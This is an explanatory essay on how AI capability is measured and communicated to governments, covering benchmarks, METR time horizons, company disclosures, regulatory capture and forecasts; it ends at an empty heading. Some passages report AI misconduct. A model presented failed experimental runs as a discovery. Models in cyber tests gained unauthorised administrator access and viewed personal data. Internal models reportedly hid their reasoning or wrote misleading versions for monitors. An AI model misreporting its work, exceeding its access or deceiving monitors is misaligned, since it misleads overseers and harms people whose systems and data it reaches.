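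AI clearly became much better at mathematics in those months, but the 93-point rise doesn't measure how much better. As Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* explains, a benchmark can distinguish models only while they are neither too weak nor too strong for it. If all its problems are about equally hard, a modest improvement can take models from solving almost none to solving almost all. After that, the score barely rises however much models improve, so it understates the difference between a very good model and a better one.

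Adamczewski and Bloom built a harder test from 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved by August 2026. They gave each of five models $300 of computing per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. Someone could quote Astra's 98% on Tier 4 to impress a legislator, or the 3% to reassure her.

The 3% also understates what AI can do with more money or expert guidance. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, and said that Claude Fable 5 had helped discover it. A fixed budget makes models easier to compare, but a government that wants to know the most a well-funded laboratory could achieve also needs results at larger budgets.

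### Scores and real work

Benchmark designers prefer tasks that a computer can grade, and developers train models on similar tasks because automatic grading gives immediate feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress, and the three measures that showed one mostly covered programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated in the same way.

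Epoch has therefore tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It grades the results by the standards it applies to employees, and a score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean AI could do 65% of the work. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it.

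In one task, Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models. A conventional benchmark might have given Astra credit for code that ran without errors.

A month later Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of Epoch's general index, which combines many benchmarks. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. The models also ranked their own output above better work by people, so grading with AI, which is cheaper, would probably have produced higher scores.

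Epoch's test covers a few kinds of task at one research organisation, so another employer might find a smaller gap between the two models or rank them in the opposite order. Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task from the test once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and now partly automates that job. If a test drops tasks once models have mastered them, its average score can rise little while AI takes over more of the work.

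### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's time horizon, the measure it applied to Mythos Preview, is popular partly because it gives a length of time instead of a percentage. The fitted curve relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of human working time, and the horizon h is where that chance falls to 50%. The same curve gives the task length t for any other success rate p:

t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/b)

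where b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take a model with a horizon of 16 hours and, for illustration, let b be 1. The model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 4 hours, 95% of the time on tasks of about 50 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 10 minutes. An employer who needs 99% reliability would find this "16-hour" model much less useful than it sounds.

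A model with a 50% success rate on 16-hour tasks might reliably complete half of them and always fail the others, like the second model in the table of attempts, rather than have an even chance on each one.

METR's estimates are least certain for the best models. The suite it used for Mythos Preview had only five tasks of 16 hours or more, so solving one more would raise a model's success rate at that length by 20 percentage points. If a model solves nearly every task, there are few failures to show where its ability ends. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR researcher, gives Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is much further from the estimate than the lower one because the suite could rule out a short horizon more easily than a very long one.

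The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the times of people who succeeded, and has only estimates for some long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 16 hours could really be 7 or 37.

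The trend is more reliable than any single estimate. In ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10%. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor, and the growth rate stays the same. An uneven error would be more serious. If METR timed its fastest experts on the hardest tasks, for instance, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and METR would understate progress.

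Even if the doubling time is reliable, some doublings can be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

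METR has repeatedly had to add harder tasks. In January 2026 it enlarged the suite and re-estimated 14 models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that the new figures mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. By March, according to Cotra, the enlarged suite was nearly saturated. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and open-ended ones that people have to grade.

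AI models kept improving on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Grading them takes skilled people's time, and the graders may disagree.

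### From the graph to the headline

METR's graph has had an audience far beyond specialists. *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, a February 2026 news story from the British radio station Coast FM, describes the tech world as hanging on the graph's latest update. The story told readers that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months, but the doubling was in the length of software tasks that models could complete half the time. A model that can complete software tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as good at software, and it may be no better at other kinds of work.

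According to Faisal's headline, AI "Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work". The headline omits the 50% success rate and generalizes from a set of technical tasks to work in general, though it adds that AI "Still Fails the Judgment Test". Accounts of the same update also conflict. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on work that requires judgement, and does not mention the improvement.

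Forecasters extend the graph into the future. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* projected that agents would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks if the trend continued for another two to four years. *AI 2027* based its scenario partly on a similar extrapolation. Extrapolations can also be too low. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and within weeks Opus 4.6 had reached about half of that.

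In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that such forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. OpenAI and Google have published data on tasks that their staff gave to models. Naam used the same models' scores on Epoch's index to estimate their METR-style horizons at an 80% success rate. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

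Some of that gap may come from how the comparison was made. Naam's horizons are conversions from another index rather than METR's own measurements, and staff may give a model jobs that nobody could complete, though Naam tries to answer this objection. The size of the gap also depends on which models are compared, so critics of the graph, like its enthusiasts, can choose a comparison that produces a striking number. When Naam compared OpenAI's data with an estimate for the best model available on 1 September, the ratio was 133 instead of 33.

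Official reports make similar choices, usually with more care. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that agents could reliably complete half-hour tasks. A month earlier, METR's longest time horizon was about five hours, at a 50% success rate. Two ministers who each heard one of these figures could both have accurate information and still form very different beliefs about AI. The half-hour figure is the better guide to whether a department can leave a model to work unsupervised, while the five-hour figure better reflects the danger that a rule on hacking would address.

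## What AI companies tell customers, investors and governments

AI companies can also choose which accurate figures to give each audience, but what they tell customers soon reaches investors and regulators. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The figures come from Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, which is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would design and train their own successors. Anthropic warns there that this might increase the risk of people losing control of AI.

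Drew wrote in *Anthropic Sounds Alarm on Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic had "boasted" about the 80% figure. "Alarm" and "boasted" both fit the announcement, because a company can't warn that its product is dangerously powerful without claiming that it is powerful. A software firm could take the figure as a reason to buy Claude, and a senator could take it as a reason to hold a hearing.

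### What each audience rewards

| Audience | Gains from seeming more capable | Gains from seeming less capable |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | More sales and higher prices | Fewer disappointed buyers, less fear of AI that acts on its own |
| Investors | A higher valuation | Less fear of lawsuits and restrictions, results that beat expectations |
| Recruits | Researchers who want to work on the best models | Researchers who don't want to build something dangerous |
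| Legislators | Influence over new laws, support for a strategic industry | Less demand for strict rules |
| Regulators | Government contracts and cooperation | Fewer tests and delays |
| The public | More users | Less fear for jobs, less opposition to data centres |

A company may have one of these incentives without acting on it. The table also simplifies the effect of warnings about danger, which can attract the same people they might be expected to frighten. Anthropic courts business customers by stressing its concern for safety, and *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes the combination of AI's enormous risk and potential as, in some ways, AI's main selling point. For example, a bank that thinks AI agents could do serious damage has a reason to buy them from the company most concerned about that damage.

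Warnings can attract staff too. One recruit, Coxon, joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI. But employees who care about safety can embarrass the company. When an Anthropic researcher resigned in September, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", it made national news just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

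### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company must submit to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before first selling shares to the public. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages. They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing for Meta's flotation, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Length alone is weak evidence of how worried a company is, because companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks, according to Jay Ritter, an expert on flotations cited in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

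Anthropic's S-1 filing gives investors an uncommon warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It adds that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also discloses that four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model became an administrator, changed settings and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

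Anthropic described its use of AI in research differently to different audiences. Its June essay gave the public the striking figures about code. In August, its risk report said AI had made research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its S-1, the company told investors that Claude writes "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly does research, including on safety. It also warned them that a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from its developers' intentions, could undermine that work.

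An eightfold rise in code and a less than twofold rise in research speed can both be accurate. Suppose programming takes 50 days of a 100-day research project, and AI makes it eight times faster. The other 50 days don't change, so the project now takes

50 + 50/8 ≈ 56 days

and research is only about 1.8 times as fast. (Writing eight times as much code isn't quite the same as programming eight times faster, since some of the code may be unnecessary.) A reader who saw only the June figures could easily overestimate how much AI had accelerated research.

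In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, argues that the S-1 makes the opposite mistake by playing down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering problems. In his view, Anthropic wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

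Mills, by contrast, found the filing unusually candid. They disagree partly because they judge it by different standards. The filing is alarming for a prospectus, but milder than what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said. He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, while a warning that AI "could" pose an existential risk would be true even if the chance were one in a million.

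Mowshowitz also reads the S-1 as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, on the grounds that Anthropic would otherwise lose to its rivals. If he is right, Anthropic told the public that recursive self-improvement is a reason to prepare to slow down, and told investors that the company must achieve it. Anthropic might sincerely believe both, but an investor and a legislator would form different ideas of what it intends to do.

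The State of AI argues that investors should take the S-1 more seriously than the essays, because the company faces legal liability for what it tells them. That liability is a good reason to believe the filing's factual statements, such as its account of the four models' unauthorised access, but a weaker reason to believe that the risks it lists are likely. A shareholder who loses money can sue over a risk the company left out, but has little to complain about if it lists a disaster that never happens, so the company's lawyers have good reason to include even remote dangers.

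The warnings didn't drive investors away. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Its shares closed 17% above their offer price on the first day, even though American share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). But this doesn't show that talk of danger helped sell the shares. Investors had heard Amodei's warnings for years, so the price may already have reflected most of what was in the S-1.

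### Boasts and admissions from other companies

OpenAI similarly combined claims about AI's ability with warnings about its danger. On 8 September, it told reporters about a mathematical breakthrough and said it was training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model (Fortune, 2026). Training had begun only 11 days earlier, so the claim was largely a forecast. In November, its co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be uncontrollable if it far exceeded human understanding (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

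Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis was milder the same day, endorsing a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. VandeHei and Allen's column was headlined "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!", which fits Amodei's proposals better than Hassabis's endorsement. Similarly, Fortune described Anthropic's June essay as urging an industry-wide pause. In the sentence Scientific American quoted, Anthropic said only that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause. People who learn about company warnings from headlines may therefore think the warnings were stronger than they were.

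Some statements lower expectations. On 10 November Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, said that xAI's forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the International Business Times UK reported. People usually find an admission more believable than a boast, because it could lose the speaker sales. But Musk also predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months. Customers who heard both statements might wait for Grok 5 instead of buying a rival's product, and investors would be less disappointed by Grok 4.8.

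Meta has acted more like an ordinary advertiser. Its private testing on Chatbot Arena helped it present Llama 4 to users as favourably as possible. In September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceX backed a slower pace of development, but Meta's leaders were not among them. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises the four leaders' position as putting safety ahead of growth.

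### Two charges of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's proposals for federal oversight "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. He argues that testing and audits have fixed costs that large companies can absorb and small ones can't. If a rule cost every developer $20 million a year, a start-up with annual revenue of $40 million would spend half its revenue on compliance. Anthropic would spend about 0.03%, assuming its revenue stayed at the $16.8 billion a quarter it had in the third quarter of 2026.

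Sacks made this charge easier to check in October, when a safety bill written by Anthropic began to circulate in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill counts models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, and that Sacks warned it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. If a modern chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours and cost roughly $14 million. Many start-ups could afford that, and the price will fall as chips improve. Sacks's prediction is plausible unless the bill also exempts small companies.

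But a badly placed threshold doesn't show why Anthropic chose it. A company might choose 10^25 FLOP to hinder start-ups, or because it underestimated how quickly computing would become cheaper. Safety advocates also have a reason to cover smaller models, because people can download some of them and remove their safeguards. Sacks himself thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

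Critics on the left also worry about capture, but they fear rules that are too weak. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that applied to everyone could preserve Anthropic's lead.

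These two kinds of capture would lead to different lobbying. If Sacks is right, large companies are likely to seek demanding rules that also apply to small competitors. If Noah and Karpf's fears are justified, large companies are likely to talk about strict oversight in public and then work to weaken it.

The evidence on lobbying is mostly anecdotal. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of opposing independent agencies, whistleblower protections and enforcement before harm occurs while presenting itself as a supporter of robust oversight. If the accusation is accurate, it supports the second account more than Sacks's. But a critic can pick the worst examples, and a company can oppose one version of a rule without opposing the rule itself.

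Anthropic's bill raised a similar dispute because it would have overridden state AI laws, something the company had broadly opposed. Anthropic replied that it opposes overriding state laws unless rigorous federal rules replace them. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that a senior policy official at the company later walked back parts of the bill. She also reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator and computer scientist, accused OpenAI of making vague proposals while ultimately wanting to block state regulation. OpenAI replied that it has engaged with both parties and with statehouses across the country. A better test would compare each company's public statements about a sample of bills with the amendments its lobbyists requested.

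### Are the warnings sincere?

A warning is better evidence of danger when issuing it harms the company. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's next model is dangerous. Suppose also that the company would issue a warning 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 60% of the time if it weren't, because warnings attract customers. A warning should then raise the official's estimate only to 27%. If warnings harmed the company enough to reduce that 60% to 10%, a warning should raise the estimate to 69%.

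Anthropic's dispute with the government is good evidence that it will give up money for some principles. In February 2026 it refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump then announced that he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A district court largely sided with it in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. In its S-1, Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or not buy at all. But the dispute was about how the government may use AI, so it is weaker evidence that Anthropic believes its warnings of extinction.

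As a more direct test, Sacks proposed in September that companies worried about the pace of AI should slow down without asking the government for anything in return, and said that liability for harmful products should discipline the industry (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). By the end of November Amodei had disclosed that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed training its next model by six weeks. That partly meets Sacks's test, but six weeks is a short delay, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the company would have waited anyway.

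Other decisions fit the marketing explanation better. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its safety framework's commitment to pause, the same month it raised $30 billion. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that the company loosened its safety promises step by step, each time at a higher valuation. This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic's valuation rose so steeply that any change to its promises, looser or stricter, would probably have come at a higher valuation than the last. The removal itself is stronger evidence, since it freed the company from a promise that might have become expensive.

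The State of Brand makes a similar criticism of the June essay. Anthropic offered to slow down only if rivals verifiably did so too, and the systems for verifying this don't yet exist, so it gave up nothing by making the offer during the share sale. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company but won't slow down on its own. However, a company that sincerely feared careless rivals would also refuse to slow down alone, so Anthropic's refusal doesn't show whether its stated fears are sincere or marketing.

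In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Many of them presumably own shares that would lose value if growth slowed. Some might also profit if rules held back their employers' rivals, but executives pursuing regulatory capture wouldn't need so many employees to sign.

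People with no obvious financial stake want rules too. Most Americans told Annenberg that government had done too little, and Noah supports regulation but distrusts the companies. Their support weakens the claim that only incumbents benefit from regulation, but it doesn't show what motivates the executives. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, gave the most plausible description of the June essay when he called it "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs".

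If the companies have a regulatory capture strategy, it had not led Congress to pass a law by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for oversight. By then, the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

### Do officials and voters believe the companies?

Lawmakers told Curi that AI executives alternate between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in the same appearance, and some resent it. Senator Bernie Moreno complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary", and Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Both complaints imply that the warnings are persuading somebody. But Curi quotes only a handful of politicians, so we can't tell from her report how many legislators believe the companies.

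Officials also doubt that companies will tell them about problems promptly. Amodei met Trump in late September but didn't mention safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. Anthropic told officials on 8 October and published an account on the evening of Friday 9 October. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it had finished its reviews.

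People can distrust an AI company and still believe its claims about capability. Someone who believes that Anthropic's models might escape control, for example, has a good reason not to trust Anthropic with them. Most of Pew's respondents lacked confidence in AI companies, but Pew didn't ask whether they believed what those companies said their models could do. An experiment could show people the same claim about a model and randomly attribute it to the company, a competitor or an independent tester. Brodeur and colleagues found little difference between a scientist and a journalist as messengers, but that result may not apply to a company selling AI.

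### The models outsiders can't try

In November, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought the companies could no longer safely release their strongest models. Her sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests and sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Some employees thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

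OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts it. In Mills's account, neither company denied that the internal models are much stronger. The sources are anonymous, so their account is hard to check, and employees alarmed about safety may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But some of the evidence is public, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a new attack on the mathematics behind encryption, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 November.

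A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how far behind the public is. If some measure of ability doubles every D months and the public sees models m months late, the best internal model is ahead by a factor of

2^(m/D)

Suppose the delay before public release is six months. With a doubling time of seven months, internal models could complete tasks 1.8 times as long as public models could. With the 3.6-month doubling time that METR's November update suggested, the factor would be 3.2, and a 12-month delay would raise it to about 10. The public can therefore fall further behind when progress speeds up, even if the delay before each release stays the same.

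Public knowledge lags further still, because people take time to try new products and many never pay for the best version. News stories can help, but the public hears about internal models mainly when a company announces an achievement or one causes trouble. According to Mills, unreleased models were also responsible for some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Voters can't tell from news of a proof or a hack how well a model would do everyday work.

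## Forecasters, critics, journalists and political groups

People who can't try the strongest models depend on others to interpret the companies' disclosures. In November 2026 a METR report changed several prominent forecasts. The report, published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts sharply forward. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced on 13 November that he had changed his mind too.

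### How one report moved the forecasts

The AI Futures Project forecasts two milestones. The first, Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without it. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is reached when AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect the first milestone to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give the second a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Before this update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the first milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

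The forecasters calculated that METR's estimate implies AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That matches attributing 80% of a doubling to AI when effects multiply (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3, for which the same calculation puts AI's contribution at 1.2 to 2.4. The forecasters then tried several ways of projecting the trend.

| Method | Date of Superhuman AI Researcher |
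|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", or skill in choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of their full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These dates are not independent, because they are all projected from evidence that AI has recently sped up, and much of that evidence comes from Anthropic or from researchers' self-reports. The February date also assumes that METR was right. In August, the same model with Kokotajlo's assumptions had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November.

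A surprise this large is a reason to doubt the measurement as well as the model. Suppose, using invented figures, that METR had an 80% chance of reporting such a speed-up if it were real and a 15% chance if it were not. Someone who had thought there was a 4% chance of a real speed-up should then have raised that to only 18% after the report. But the 4% came from a model that its makers now think was wrong, so a fair starting point would be higher.

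Anyone can check the forecasters' record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Their opponents Narayanan and Kapoor, in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, call Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI's technical progress "eerily accurate". They add that he mostly got the direction of its social effects wrong, which he has conceded.

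The group is funded by donations and grants, according to the profile *AI Futures Project*. It wants the industry to pause, so predicting that advanced AI will arrive soon helps its case. But it pushed its forecast dates back in late 2025, then moved them earlier in spring 2026, when Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could replace a company's programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

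Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the November revision but put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting. He also asked why anyone had needed METR to convince them of what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace. One reason is that METR has no model to sell. However, Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report, redacted the most useful evidence and was about to sell shares. A legislator may hear the same warning from METR, the AI Futures Project and Patel, but all three relied partly on the same company data.

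### Mathematics as a preview

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's results in mathematics did much to persuade him. In 2024 models could barely solve problems from high-school competitions, and two years later OpenAI's models solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

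The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has proved theorems but shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel accepts this and argues that it matters less for AI research than for mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, and they value a conjecture mainly for the theory its proof may inspire, whereas an AI company mainly wants a method that makes its models measurably better, whether or not anyone understands why. AI that could only solve well-defined problems might therefore still speed up AI research enormously.

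The weak point in this evidence is that those problems are so well defined. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but finding out whether a training method works on the largest models may take weeks and a great deal of computation. When Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a research task, the model mistook its own failed runs for a discovery. Some of Patel's other evidence also measures how much researchers use AI rather than how much they gain from it. For example, he notes that the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over the summer.

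Two weeks later Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast. They disagreed about a feedback loop in which better AI uses a fixed stock of computers more efficiently to build still better AI. Kokotajlo thinks this loop is more likely than not to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at about 20%, because he doubts there is enough evidence that the loop would get far before stalling. His median date for full automation is 2040 (Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

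Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but he and Kokotajlo agreed that even Erdil's odds justify a serious plan. Like Ruth and Peter, they can agree on measures that require little sacrifice and still disagree about one that requires a lot.

Both Erdil and Patel have commercial ties to the industry. A pause would cost Erdil's employer money. Patel's sponsors have included xAI's Grok Bot (Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*) and WorkOS, a software firm that sells to OpenAI and Anthropic. There is no sign that a sponsor influenced his forecast, and he had spent the previous year and a half arguing publicly that models lacked basic learning abilities. Erdil made predictions that people can soon check. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

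### Why a capable model may change little

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates the invention of better methods, the development of products that use them, and people's adoption of those products. Different factors limit the speed of each. A hospital, for instance, needs a product that fits its records system, staff who trust it and rules about who is liable for its mistakes. A better model supplies none of these, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on AI being weak. They expect the largest economic effects to take decades even if test scores rise quickly.

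In June 2026 they applied this argument to programming, the occupation in which AI had advanced furthest. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases. If writing code takes a share s of the work behind a release and becomes eight times faster, releases rise by a factor of

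1 / (1 − s + s/8)

which equals 1.3 when s is about 26%. Older studies found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time on coding, so the result is about what one would expect if AI had sped up the coding and nothing else. Federal Reserve economists likewise found that the employment of software engineers was still growing, though about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

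The evidence from inside AI companies is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. In September, Anthropic published a chart showing that AI was leading a growing share of its research tasks. Narayanan replied that delegating tasks is not the same as automating a whole process, which in turn is not the same as faster progress or an intelligence explosion. METR's November estimate suggests that automation had sped up progress at one company, at least on well-specified tasks. It doesn't show that the acceleration will reinforce itself, or that the rest of the economy will adopt the results faster. Narayanan and Kapoor have acknowledged that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

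Slow adoption alone is not enough to support their policy argument. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they concede that an attacker can use AI to cause harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. They are responding to Thompson (2026), who accepts in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that AI will change employment slowly but thinks its unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release.

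Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such limits gain only a few months, because freely downloadable models soon catch up, and that governments would need ever harsher controls to keep the limits working. They prefer *resilience*, which means strengthening society's defences whatever the source of the attack. Examples include paying people to find flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They admit that this requires many agencies to cooperate, which the US government does badly. If AI improves as fast as Lifland and colleagues expect, a few months' delay might also help defenders more than Narayanan and Kapoor allow.

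Narayanan does favour regulating one kind of AI development: fully closed-loop self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human oversight. He calls it a more important and tractable target than training compute. It is also the process Kokotajlo fears most.

Universities and foundations employ or support the two men, who are also writing a book about their thesis. They have made some testable predictions, including that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections. But they decline to describe the world of 2035 in detail, because they think such scenarios make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. As a result, they have made fewer dated predictions that could prove wrong than the AI Futures Project has.

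### GPT-5 and the slowdown that wasn't

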